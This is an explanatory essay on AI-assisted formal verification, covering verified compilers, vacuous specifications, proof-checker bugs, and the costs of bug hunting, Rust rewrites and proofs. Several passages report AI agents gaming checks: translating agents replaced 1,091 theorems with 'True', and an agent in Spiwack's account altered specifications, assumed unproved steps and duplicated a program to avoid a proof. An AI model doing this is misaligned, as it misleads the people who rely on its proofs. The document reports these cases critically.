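Kohli and Chaudhuri say the proof has more than three million lines, while EconoTimes says about 6.5 million. If people had to read 1% of it, those 30,000 to 65,000 lines would take one person 150 to 325 hours at 200 lines an hour. That is manageable for a program that protects many people's private messages, but it would be a lot to ask of a volunteer who maintains a small library.

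DeepMind also tested the system by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Each time, the agents proved that the altered version was insecure. Such a proof shows that the problem is real, whereas an attempt to prove the code secure can fail because the code is wrong, because the theorem lacks a necessary assumption, or because the model isn't good enough. The test covered only two bugs, though, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

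### A verified compiler in six weeks

AI can also help with maintenance, which has been one of the biggest obstacles to using verified software. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes moving CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean. The original is 149,038 lines of Rocq in 154 modules. One expert directed many AI agents in parallel and finished in about six weeks. By comparison, the first version of CompCert, which was much shorter, took about three person-years.

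The agents porting CompCert from Rocq to Lean had much more to work with than its creators did, since the compiler's design and a complete proof already existed. But Rocq and Lean have different libraries and slightly different logics, so many of the proofs needed a new approach.

The researchers divided the compiler into 166 units so that the agents could work at the same time. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, leaving most of the proofs for later. Other agents then compared the translations with the originals. Their first review found 1,091 theorem statements that the translating agents had replaced with `True`.

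Lean accepts such a theorem because `True` is trivially true, so the project had compiled without errors. Without a check, the port would have kept 1,091 theorems that proved nothing useful. The researchers did 11 broad rounds of review and repair before having the agents prove the real statements at scale. The agents and the expert eventually completed all 4,908 proofs on the project's list.

The expert gave the agents technical direction in only three of 1,071 interactions, while 88.8% concerned organizing the work. At the earlier rate of $280,000 a year, six weeks of an expert's time costs about $32,000, or 22 cents per line of the original Rocq, excluding the cost of the AI.

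Nobody has proved that the Lean compiler is equivalent to the original, so the researchers also compared the two by differential testing. Both compilers produced identical code for 18,807 test programs, some of them random, at the last stage the researchers compared. The parts of CompCert that had no proof before, such as the part that reads the source code, still have none.

The researchers then asked GPT-6 Astra to make the compiler produce faster programs without breaking its correctness theorem. They gave it 24 hours of active work on each version. On 29 small programs, its best Lean version cut running time by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert, and its best Rocq version by 2.3%. The researchers ran the experiment only once on each version, so part of the gap may be due to chance or to differences between the two starting versions.

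The more important finding for defenders is that an agent could change a verified compiler in a day and repair the proof as it went. The team that maintains seL4 took years to prove its real-time features correct. If agents can do this reliably on other projects, developers will have less need to choose between adding features and keeping a proof valid.

### Bugs found by trying to prove code correct

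Attempting a proof can also uncover bugs. In the Anthropic study, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some others appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try because it needs to run many small tests quickly.

A proof forces the agent to consider unusual cases that programmers tend to skip. CPython, for example, has a C function that works out how many numbers are in a range. To count from `lo` up to but not including `hi` in steps of `step`, it calculates:

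1 + (hi − 1 − lo) / step

The division drops any remainder. Counting from 0 to 10 in steps of 3 gives 1 + 9/3 = 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. This is simple until the numbers get close to 2^64, where a proof has to show that the formula still works even though C's arithmetic wraps around to zero.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy this function and thousands of others into Lean. Before any proving starts, the agent runs each copy and real Python on tens of thousands of inputs to check that the results agree. A second agent then reviews the work. By November 9, reviewers had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had grown to 613,318 lines of Lean with 18,898 theorems and lemmas.

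The work led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are minor, but about 55 of them let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. This approach is simpler than a proof about compiled code, but it gives a weaker guarantee, because the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only testing and review check that those copies match the program people run.

Smaller projects have had similar results. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, asked Opus 5.5 to formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed fixes, some for race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but caution that it doesn't show the remaining code is correct.

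Patching these bugs adds to the maintainers' backlog. But a completed proof shows that the patched code has no remaining bugs of the kind the proof covers, which ordinary bug hunting can't show.

### What is still out of reach

Program size is the clearest limit. At 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, a large program with 20 million instructions would need about 670 million lines of proof, nearly four times as many as the whole Anthropic study produced. This assumes that proofs grow in proportion to the program, but they may well grow faster because distant parts of a large program can affect each other.

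Andrews and Zhang have made a determined effort on CPython, a large program, and estimate that they have covered 16% of it, excluding code with nothing to check. The share is 35% for built-in types such as lists, 10% for the core of the interpreter and 9% for the standard library. Browsers and the Linux kernel are many times larger than CPython.

Cost adds to the problem. Lim and colleagues write that researchers still need to reduce the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) needed for a proof. They also suggest reusing proofs for code that several programs share. Otherwise, agents may have to prove the same library function safe many times.

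Programs with several threads are hard to prove correct even when they are small. The models of Linux in the Anthropic and Zellic projects allow only one thread, while most large programs have several. With two threads, a proof has to cover every order in which their steps could happen, and if each thread takes 10 steps, there are 184,756 possible orders.

Proofs about threads are possible, as Aria's work on Iris shows. Researchers have also verified xv6, a small teaching kernel, including how it runs on several processor cores at once. xv6 has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and verifying it took 102 days, including the time to build the tools. The same methods are still far from being able to handle Linux, which has tens of millions of lines.

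A browser poses an additional difficulty because its JavaScript engine generates new machine code while it runs, to make web pages faster. A proof about the compiled browser would therefore also have to cover all the code the engine could generate.

Libraries that keep data in memory between calls are a nearer target. Lim and colleagues have published verification harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge for AI agents. Each harness treats its input as a list of calls, such as "open, read, read, close", and runs any sequence that the library's rules permit. A proof about a harness would therefore cover every program that uses the library properly. It would also be much harder to write, because the sequence can be any length and each call may depend on what earlier ones left in memory.

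Writing these harnesses requires knowing the rules for using each library, which developers often haven't written down. Lim's team had agents work out the rules from the code and documentation, then checked the results by hand. People would have to agree on what a word processor or a hospital's booking system should do before anyone could prove it correct. Lim's team therefore thinks, as Tolmach and Klaus do, that the main bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove.

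## What can go wrong in software that has a checked proof?

A proof can pass every check and still establish little about the program people use, even if that program is just a sorting function.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a function sorts lists correctly, and specifies that the output must be in order. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, this could look as follows:

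```dafny
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (out: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |out| - 1 ==> out[i] <= out[i+1]
{
  return [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` is a postcondition, a statement about the result that Dafny has to prove. It requires each number in the output to be no larger than the next. The function ignores its input and always returns an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order, so Dafny accepts it. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, uses a similar example and says that many newcomers to verification make this mistake.

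Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't fix the problem, since the function could turn [3, 1, 3] into [0, 0, 0]. Even if both lists must also contain the same values, [1, 1, 3] would pass. The missing condition is that each number occurs equally often in both lists:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(out) == multiset(input)
```

Now only [1, 3, 3] is acceptable, and Dafny rejects the function that returns an empty list.

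A specification can also guarantee nothing because its assumptions can never be met. The earlier specification for `read_name` covered messages of 1 to N bytes. If someone set N to 0 by mistake, no message would qualify, and the theorem would be true even of the version that overflows. Such a proof is called vacuous. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI model that made a false claim provable in a similar way. The claim was about a number x for which 3^x = 5, and the model declared x to be a whole number, although no whole number satisfies that equation.

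Verified software has had flaws because part of its specification was vacuous, or empty. Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified smart contract, a program that controls money on a blockchain, in which Notional Finance found a double-spending flaw in January 2022. People had read the contract's specification without noticing the vacuous part.

### How often does AI write proofs that establish little?

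AI can write the code, the specification and the proof together, with nobody reading any of them. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, distinguish three ways in which the result can fail:

- The verifier rejects the proof.
- The verifier accepts the proof, but no postcondition refers to the specification that the program was supposed to meet.
- The program meets its specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted.

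The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for short coding puzzles, ten times per puzzle. They followed a 2025 prototype and copied its prompt exactly.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
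| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 99.1% figure is the share of programs for which Dafny proved everything it had to prove. But for 94.7% of those programs, it had no postcondition about the result to prove, only more basic facts such as that the program eventually stops.

These results also don't show that 98% of AI-written proofs are worthless. The example in the copied prompt has no postcondition and puts the expected answers in tests, which Dafny assumes will pass. Claude's programs mostly had the same form. Vempaty and colleagues also caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification. Most of the code was right, though the proofs gave little reason to think so. Of the HumanEval programs, 92.6% passed the benchmark's original tests.

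Emergence AI's *VCG* describes the company's own system, which now rejects any proof that doesn't refer to the specification. About 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted before the company added this check would have failed it. But the check can't detect an incorrect specification. On two sets of Rust puzzles, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests, though some of those failures may come from faulty tests or from the translation into Rust.

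In the second set, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed a stricter set of checks, which included running the postcondition on right and wrong answers. The tasks are short puzzles and Opus 4.7 is an older model, so the exact rates may not apply to current work on real software.

### Planting bugs to test a specification

Developers can test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. If the proof still succeeds, the specification has a gap. A tool that replaced the body of a correct sorting function with `return []` would expose the gap in the first specification above.

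Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) automate this test in *DafnyCert*. Their tool makes many small changes to a program, keeps the altered versions that Dafny still accepts, and runs them beside the original on generated inputs. If two versions give different outputs, the researchers call the specification weak because it allows both.

The tool can also prove that a specification is strong, meaning that it allows exactly one output for each permitted input. Let Q(x, y) mean that the specification allows output y for input x. Since the existing program already shows that at least one output is possible, the tool has to prove that there is never a second:

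If Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂), then y₁ = y₂.

The corrected sorting specification meets this condition, because only one ordered list contains exactly the numbers in the input.

Silva and colleagues found weak specifications in 3,323 (85%) of 3,910 verified Dafny methods from two benchmarks. One method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its specification only requires the answer to be at least zero. A version that always returns 0 therefore also passes, even though the original returns 462 on one input. The benchmark had labeled this specification strong. Among the single-method files in that benchmark, 70.2% of the specifications labeled strong turned out to be weak.

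Real projects have specification gaps too, although benchmarks may contain worse specifications than carefully built systems do. Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. They looked for stricter specifications that the existing program also met, then asked whether the developers had meant to include the extra condition. A weak specification isn't always a mistake. For example, a route planner might be free to return any of several equally short routes.

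*Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* (Ji, 2024) reports 13 confirmed blind spots in one open-source codebase and 21 in another. *MutDafny* (2025) planted bugs in 794 Dafny programs, and a manual review of some of the results found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code.

Tests that take less work also help. On the blog Proofs and Intuitions, Feng and Sergey (2026) report that testing with random inputs exposed missing conditions in 10% of the AI-written specifications in leading benchmarks. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi look for code that a developer could replace with anything without breaking the proof.

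There is good evidence that developers can find many specification errors by testing. But Goldweber and colleagues point out that their method may miss a mistake that appears in both the code and the specification. Planting bugs also won't reveal a requirement that nobody thought of.

### When the specification or the model is wrong

A specification can be detailed and still wrong. The company Cryspen makes libcrux, a Rust library of partly verified cryptography. It includes ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on encryption keys that should resist quantum computers. One step scales a small number x by a factor of 3329/2^d and rounds the result. The usual way to round is to add half the divisor, then divide and drop the remainder:

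(3329 × x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d

According to Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), libcrux's formal specification always added 1664, which is right only for the reverse calculation. When x is 0 and d is 4, the answer should be 0, but the specification gave 1664/16 = 104.

The Rust code used the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it matched the incorrect specification should have failed. But the project's build accepted that part without checking the proof, even though the documentation listed it as verified. The build also skipped slow proofs by default, and one of those relied on the false claim that numbers up to 4,095 fit in a single bit.

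Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with Cryspen, which it calls CE Labs. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives Cryspen's side and says nobody has found bugs in the verified code. That can be true even if Symbolic Software is right, because the errors it reported were in the specification and proofs. Such errors remove a reason to believe the running code is correct, though they don't introduce bugs into it.

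Many verification experts reply that specifications are short enough for people to read carefully, and the record partly supports them. Bhargavan reports that Project Everest's HACL* library has about 245,000 lines of verified source code, and that its developers found errors in the specifications only twice in nine years. Langley had AI prove four properties of a decompression table, each of which can be stated in one English sentence.

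But reading isn't enough. The ten bugs that Goldweber and colleagues found were in published systems, several of them built by experts. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) describes having an AI agent write and verify a small logic solver. Spiwack has a doctorate in the field and still wrote a 50-line statement that lacked conditions the proof needed. For a larger project, such as DeepMind's Signal proof, people may have to read tens of thousands of lines.

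The model of the program or machine can also be wrong, as CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor was. AI can introduce a new kind of error by describing a familiar design instead of the actual code. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude for a model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Claude mostly reproduced the appendix of the paper that introduced etcd's underlying method. Models written by leading AI systems scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on matching the code.

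Automatic translators avoid this kind of guessing but can also have faults. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into a form suitable for proof, and concludes that some of its steps distort behavior that matters for security. Proofs about compiled programs don't need such a translator, but Keles still considers their trusted part "huge".

### Properties that nobody stated

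The corrected sorting specification puts no limit on running time. A function could try every possible order until it found the right one, and the proof would still be valid. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, so anyone who could send 20 numbers to a server running this function could keep it busy for years. Spiwack found that agents would worsen a function's algorithm if that made the proof easier, and advises reading the generated code even when it has a full specification.

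Running time can also reveal secrets. If a program compares two keys byte by byte and stops at the first difference, it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes match. Cryptographers therefore write code that performs the same steps whatever the secret is. Bhargavan warns that a compiler can turn such code back into code whose path depends on the secret, and says that Cryspen doesn't prove the compiled version of libcrux free of such leaks. Some tools can rule out certain leaks in low-level code, but a proof that the output is correct doesn't by itself rule them out. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing either.

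### Code outside the proof

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. The agents had proved that compressing and then decompressing any input under one gigabyte returns the original. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude look for bugs. After 105 million fuzzing runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the program's own Lean code.

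It did find a crash in the code that reads archives, which had no proof and used a size stated in the file without checking it. It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

Cryptographic libraries have a similar record. Most of the bugs that users have found in HACL* were in the small amount of unverified C code that connects the library to different platforms. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library, nine of them in code without proofs. One of those nine caused real decryption failures in Signal.

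The proof checker is also software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that Lean marked a very short, bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug responsible affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Keles reports that when people assess a new Lean proof, they now discuss whether an AI model could have exploited a bug like this, and that a separate tool called comparator is becoming the standard way to validate such proofs.

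### Code that changes after the proof

Any change to the code can invalidate a proof, so Cryspen requires every change to pass verification before it is merged, according to Bhargavan. That helps only if the automatic check covers all the proofs, and Symbolic Software found no configuration in libcrux that ever turned on the slow ones. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but sees an important difference between projects in how well they run their proofs and document the proofs' limits.

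Weak specifications become more dangerous as code changes. Suppose a team proves that a correct sorting function returns an ordered list, but the specification doesn't require the list to keep every number. Later, someone speeds up the function and accidentally makes it drop duplicates. The proof still passes because the output is still ordered, so the team may trust the new version.

Spiwack found an AI agent effective at repairing proofs after a change, but it also cheated. It changed specifications, assumed steps it was supposed to prove, and once duplicated the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. Spiwack recommends keeping the few statements that matter in a separate place, where people will notice any change.

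### Is deciding what to prove now the hard part?

Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, think specification is now the main bottleneck. Their example is a queue shared by several threads. Before proving anything, somebody has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, whether the program can run out of memory, and which operations other threads can interrupt. A proof checker can't make these choices, and rewarding an AI agent for finishing the proof encourages it to choose a specification that is too easy to prove.

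Keles agrees, but is more concerned about who will check the result. People can test a bug report by trying the one failing input it gives, but a proof makes a claim about every input, and one wrong definition can undermine the whole claim. When verification took years, experts had their reputations at stake and others reviewed their work closely. Keles thinks AI may have multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by a thousand, far more than those experts can review. Developers should therefore say which properties they have proved, instead of calling a whole program verified.

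Emergence AI's results support the view that specifications are a bottleneck. On three sets of Python tests, VCG's programs passed 14 to 16 percentage points less often than code that the same model wrote without proofs. The company mainly blames AI-written specifications that deviated from the task, though the model may also have memorized some answers that it reproduced when writing without proofs.

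Some properties, however, need little specification. "Never touches forbidden memory" means much the same for an image decoder as for a mail server, so nobody has to describe what either program does. Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries are strong evidence that this approach works at scale, within the limits of each test program. Memory safety does not stop a file server from showing one customer another's documents. To prevent that, somebody has to write down who may see what, and Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, points out that whether such rules fit their purpose is not a purely technical question.

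An old program can also serve as the specification for its replacement. Keles observed in an earlier post that most software has no other specification. This approach works well for testing, as Google's comparison of 30 million GIFs showed, but there is much less evidence that it works for proofs. Langley tried to prove that fast assembly code was equivalent to a simpler Lean version, and succeeded only with tiny functions. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, by the verification company Galois, still lists verified translation between languages as a goal. Developers would also need to decide which of the old program's behaviors to keep, since an exact copy would include its logic bugs.

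Existing tests may be a more practical starting point, because they already record some of what developers intended. *FVSpec* (Dougherty, von Hippel and colleagues, 2026) collected 11,039 tests from Python projects that each check a general rule on many generated inputs, and automatically translated 2,772 of them (25%) into Lean specifications. Somebody still has to work out what to prove for the other three-quarters and for software with no such tests.

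## Which use of AI buys the most security, and how soon?

Bug hunting usually protects users soonest, and it is the cheapest option for code with few hidden flaws. Rewriting code in a memory-safe language or proving it correct costs more at the start, but becomes better value when a program has many flaws or when defenders would otherwise have to search it again with every new AI model.

### Three ways to protect libcurl

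The C library libcurl transfers data over the internet for the curl command and many other programs, and is installed on billions of devices. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives its size as 149,000 lines. The example below counts only memory flaws, because all three approaches can remove those. An engineer's time costs $140 an hour, based on the earlier figure of $280,000 a year and 2,000 working hours.

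| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden memory flaws | 30 | Google's rate for new C and C++ code, reduced for age, gives 20 to 44 |
| AI search per 1,000 lines | $152 | DARPA's average cost per contest task; that one task covers 1,000 lines is an assumption |
| Share of flaws a search finds | Half | Assumption |
| Other reports per real flaw | 4, at 4 hours each | One of Mythos's five curl findings was a vulnerability; the hours are an assumption |
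| Patching one flaw | $3,000 | Bradley and Sastry's assumption |
| AI translation per line | 4.6 cents | The AI port of curl |
| Review of the Rust version | 274,000 lines at 200 an hour | Assumes the code grows as much as it did in that port; the speed is also an assumption |
| Proof of memory safety | $220,000 | Theorem's estimate for OpenSSL; that libcurl costs the same is an assumption |

The totals are:

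- **Bug hunt:** 149 × $152 + 15 × ($3,000 + 4 × 4 × $140) ≈ $101,000
- **Rewrite:** 149,000 × $0.046 + (274,000 ÷ 200) × $140 ≈ $199,000
- **Proof:** $220,000 + 30 × $3,000 = $310,000

The proof includes the cost of 30 patches because nobody can prove the library safe until someone has fixed its flaws.

| | Bug hunt | Rust rewrite | Memory-safety proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per thousand lines | $680 | $1,330 | $2,080 |
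| Flaws removed, of 30 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Cost per flaw removed | $6,700 | $6,600 | $10,300 |
| Cost per flaw if there are only 4 | $16,600 | $49,700 | $58,000 |
| How long the benefit lasts | Until a better model finds the rest | As long as the code stays in safe Rust | Until the code changes and the proof needs repair |
| Delay before users benefit | Weeks to months | Months to years | Weeks to months, once the proof is done |

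The result depends heavily on how many flaws are hidden in the code. If there are 30, a rewrite costs about as much per flaw as a hunt and removes twice as many. If there are only four, hunting costs about a third as much per flaw. Four may well be closer for curl, because people have studied it closely for years and Mythos found only one vulnerability in it. A neglected library of the same size could have far more than 30.

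Repeated searches narrow the gap. If each new model finds half of the remaining flaws, three rounds cost about $205,000, close to the price of the rewrite, and remove 26 of the 30 flaws. But the search price is the least certain number in the table. If a thorough search costs ten times as much, a single round costs $305,000, or about $20,300 per flaw.

Bradley and Sastry put the expected cost of a vulnerability at $27,000. At that value, hunting for bugs in libcurl pays for itself if the library has at least three hidden vulnerabilities. A memory-safe rewrite pays for itself if there are at least eight, and a proof if there are at least ten.

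The table leaves out the logic bugs that a hunt can also find and that a rewrite may add. It also leaves out the cost of translating about 11 changes a day if curl's own developers don't adopt the Rust version. At 15 minutes each, that would add $140,000 a year. The proof column is based on a theorem that covers every way a program can use libcurl. If the theorem covers only half the flaws, as a proof about a few fuzz tests might, the cost rises to $17,700 per flaw.

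### Why one proof costs $220,000 and another $1.2 billion

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the Substack blog A Strange Attractor, implies a very different price. It applies the square rule from the seL4 research to the size of the code. If a reference project with L lines took P person-years to verify, a program with n lines takes:

P × (n / L)²

The essay's reference is seL4, which has 10,000 lines of code and took 20 person-years. For libcurl, the essay's formula gives about 4,440 person-years, or $1.2 billion. If AI made the work 100 times faster, it would still cost $12 million, 56 times the figure in the table.

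The essay's price is for proving full correctness, while Theorem's price for OpenSSL presumably covers only proving the absence of crashes and memory errors, like most of its proofs with Anthropic. The square rule links proof effort to the length of the specification, and "never touch forbidden memory" doesn't get longer as a program grows. The rule may therefore not apply to memory-safety proofs, though their length still grows at least in proportion to the program.

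The essay limits the effort for proving full correctness to 7,500 person-years, a 2008 study's estimate of the effort that went into developing the Linux kernel. Without AI, that would be enough to verify a program of about 100,000 lines. A tenfold speed-up raises the limit to roughly 500,000 lines, and a hundredfold speed-up raises it to about a million. Linux has about 40 million lines, so verifying Linux would take 128 million person-years, even using the essay's more optimistic estimate of eight person-years for seL4.

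The essay's candidates for proof are therefore much smaller. Besides libcurl, they include the compression library zlib (55,000 lines), the database SQLite (156,000), and two programs that cloud companies use to run virtual machines, Firecracker (50,000) and KVM (150,000). The essay says that it has only one reference project and that it leaves out the cost of writing specifications. It also doesn't assess whether rewriting the same code in Rust would be better value.

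The essay predicted that AI would speed up verification by three to ten times over the next few years. Some results from 2026 are in that range. Lean (2026), in slides from the project behind the proof assistant, reports that Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified part of the programming language Move in 27 working days. Sergey estimated it would have taken five or six months without AI, which implies a speed-up of about four or five times. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but some new proof strategies still needed human insight.

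Other gains have been larger. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Opus 4.6 helped prove part of a compiler correct in about 96 hours, when a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a translation from Rocq to Lean that took about two person-days instead of years. In that project, a program generated the specification from the original code. Speed-ups of that size are much less likely where people have to decide what the software should do.

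### Theorem's price for a whole software collection

Theorem has also estimated the cost of verifying most of the Nix collection, a very large set of software packages installed with a tool called Nix. It estimates that verifying OpenSSL would cost about $220,000, or roughly $14 for each of the nearly 16,000 packages that depend on it. Verifying those packages' own code would cost extra.

Theorem estimates that $134 million would cover 95% of the whole collection's machine code by the end of 2027, assuming verification speed keeps doubling every two months. The 14 months from the end of October 2026 to the end of 2027 allow seven doublings, so verification would have to become 128 times faster.

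To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose that the cost of verifying a given piece of code falls as speed rises, and that Theorem spends the money evenly over the 14 months. If speed doubles every d months, the amount of code verified per dollar of monthly spending is proportional to:

(d / ln 2) × (2^(14/d) − 1)

This is about 366 when d is 2 and 35 when d is 6, so covering the same amount of code by the same date would cost 10.5 times as much when d is 6.

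| Time for speed to double | Speed at the end of 2027 | Cost of meeting the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 128 times today's | $134 million |
| 3 months | 25 times | $465 million |
| 6 months | 5 times | $1.4 billion |
| No improvement | Same as today's | $3.5 billion |

If Theorem planned to do most of the work near the end, when it is cheapest, the six-month case could cost as much as $3.4 billion. But waiting would help a lot. At the original monthly spending, with speed doubling every six months, the work would finish in mid-2029 and cost about $312 million.

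There isn't much evidence that speed will keep doubling every two months. Theorem sells verification and, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, recently raised $6 million, so it has an interest in optimistic forecasts. A LessWrong post, *please measure verification burden*, argues that researchers should measure the effort needed to prove a program, possibly in tokens. Companies that do this work by hand have never had a scientific way to estimate that effort. In the post's example, a manager wrongly guesses that a program written in two months will take two or three years to prove.

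The estimate also measures how much code is covered rather than how many flaws are removed. Some packages are far more exposed to attackers than others, and the proofs for the 123 libraries were for RISC-V, which few people use.

The other two approaches also have cost estimates. Bradley and Sastry would spend $98 million to translate 100 million lines of code into Rust. *Patching ~All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a median estimate of $1.9 billion for patching the open-source software that the internet depends on, with a range from $31 million to $168 billion. Theorem's plan could therefore cost much less than patching or much more. The post still argues that mass patching is worthwhile, but it predicts that the work would overload maintainers and leaves open who would pay.

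### How long is the defenders' head start?

The best AI models usually belong to companies that can restrict who uses them. Anyone, including attackers, can download an open-weight model and use it however they like. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that open-weight models take six to seven months to catch up on cybersecurity tasks (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). So if a new closed model can find a flaw today, defenders have about that long before an open-weight model can probably find it too.

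Defenders' real head start is often shorter, because attackers already buy illicit access to commercial models and a government may have strong models of its own. Defenders have no head start on flaws that an older model could have found.

In good conditions, six months is plenty of time to write, distribute and install a patch. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix serious flaws that Anthropic reported. Somebody then has to build and distribute the new version. The *Determinate Secure Packages CVE Remediation Dashboard* shows that Determinate Systems, which does this for its Nix customers, fixed 3,057 known vulnerabilities in the 30 days to November 18, 2026, 63% of them within three days of starting work. Organizations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw fully. These steps add up to about 60 days.

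Most flaws don't move through the steps that fast. Between May 22 and November 2, Anthropic's total of reported vulnerabilities rose by 3,491, but its count of known patches rose by only 532. The backlog roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. That period is almost as long as the head start Epoch measured. There would have to be a great many unannounced fixes to make up the difference between reports and known patches.

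Servers are among the easier machines to update, yet many run old software. *Emergency Legacy Extension now available for NixOS 25.05* (Christensen, 2026) announced that Determinate Systems was offering emergency security support, starting October 24, for a version of the NixOS operating system from May 2025. Phone updates take longer because manufacturers have to adapt and test each one, and manufacturers eventually stop supporting old models. Many routers and industrial controllers rarely or never get updates. Operators of critical infrastructure can be reluctant to install even urgent patches because an update might interrupt service.

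Finding more bugs in these devices after they are sold does little good. Manufacturers would help more by shipping them with memory-safe or proven code, even if that took an extra year.

Producing a replacement no longer takes long. Bun's port took 11 days, and DeepMind's proofs about Signal took four weeks. Getting people to use the result takes much longer. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified version of the software that secures web connections, but most developers still use OpenSSL. One reason is that miTLS has a different interface, so developers would have to rewrite their programs to switch. A Rust version of libcurl could spread within six months only if it worked with existing programs unchanged.

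With a proof about existing code, users don't have to switch libraries, and they benefit as soon as they install a version with the flaws fixed. But somebody has to redo the proof for other processors and later releases.

The head start also begins again with each new model, so defenders who only patch must repeatedly fix a new set of flaws before attackers exploit them. A rewrite that takes 18 months will be finished too late for the first two or three models, but after that, defenders no longer have to rush to patch memory errors in the rewritten library.

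### Who thinks what should come first?

Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that Mozilla's 423 security fixes in one month should be alarming, because attackers can use the same kind of model and need only one good bug. Galois wants AI to help prove critical components correct, such as those that isolate memory or control access, and calls the proof "the last patch you need". The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving also favors ambitious verification. In *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) call for it to become a national mission.

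Galois is right that patching alone favors a stronger attacker when flaws are plentiful, as the earlier model of the attacker's chances suggests. But its own example, Firefox, doesn't fit its argument well, because nobody can yet prove a browser correct and Firefox's users needed those 423 fixes. A proof also removes the need for further patches only for the property it covers, and only until the code changes. Galois has sold verification for many years, so it has a reason to stress the method's strengths.

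Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* is more cautious, though Nethermind sells proofs too. It argues that a proof is worth buying only if it costs less than living with the uncertainty, and that for most software it doesn't. The exceptions are systems where one mistake can be ruinous. Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $128 million in an attack, enough to buy more than 400 proofs at the price in the libcurl example.

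Bradley and Sastry would put rewriting in Rust first for important open-source libraries. Rust is ready now, and using it doesn't require a specification. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to have AI generate verified replacements for popular programs wholesale, because much of what those programs should do is recorded only in old emails and bug discussions. It recommends paying people to build better tools and apply them to the systems that banks, power companies and messaging apps depend on.

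That criticism applies less to translations, which start from the old code. Bradley and Sastry's preference for libraries with good tests also helps, but it excludes many of the neglected libraries that probably have the most flaws.

Hansen (2026), in *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, would combine the two approaches by proving existing code where possible and rewriting the rest. Hansen doubts that better models will be enough, because ordinary engineers must also know that proved code is possible and be comfortable asking for it. The history of miTLS supports this view.

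Others put finding and patching first. Anthropic argued when it introduced Mythos Preview that most security tools have ended up helping defenders more than attackers. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but developers now rely on them to protect important open-source projects. The comparison is encouraging in the long run, but developers took years to make fuzzing routine. Fuzzers also can't write exploits, whereas Anthropic says the improvements that make its model better at patching also make it better at exploiting. Google DeepMind, by contrast, argues in its paper on Signal that finding bugs after the fact has inherent limits even with advanced AI.

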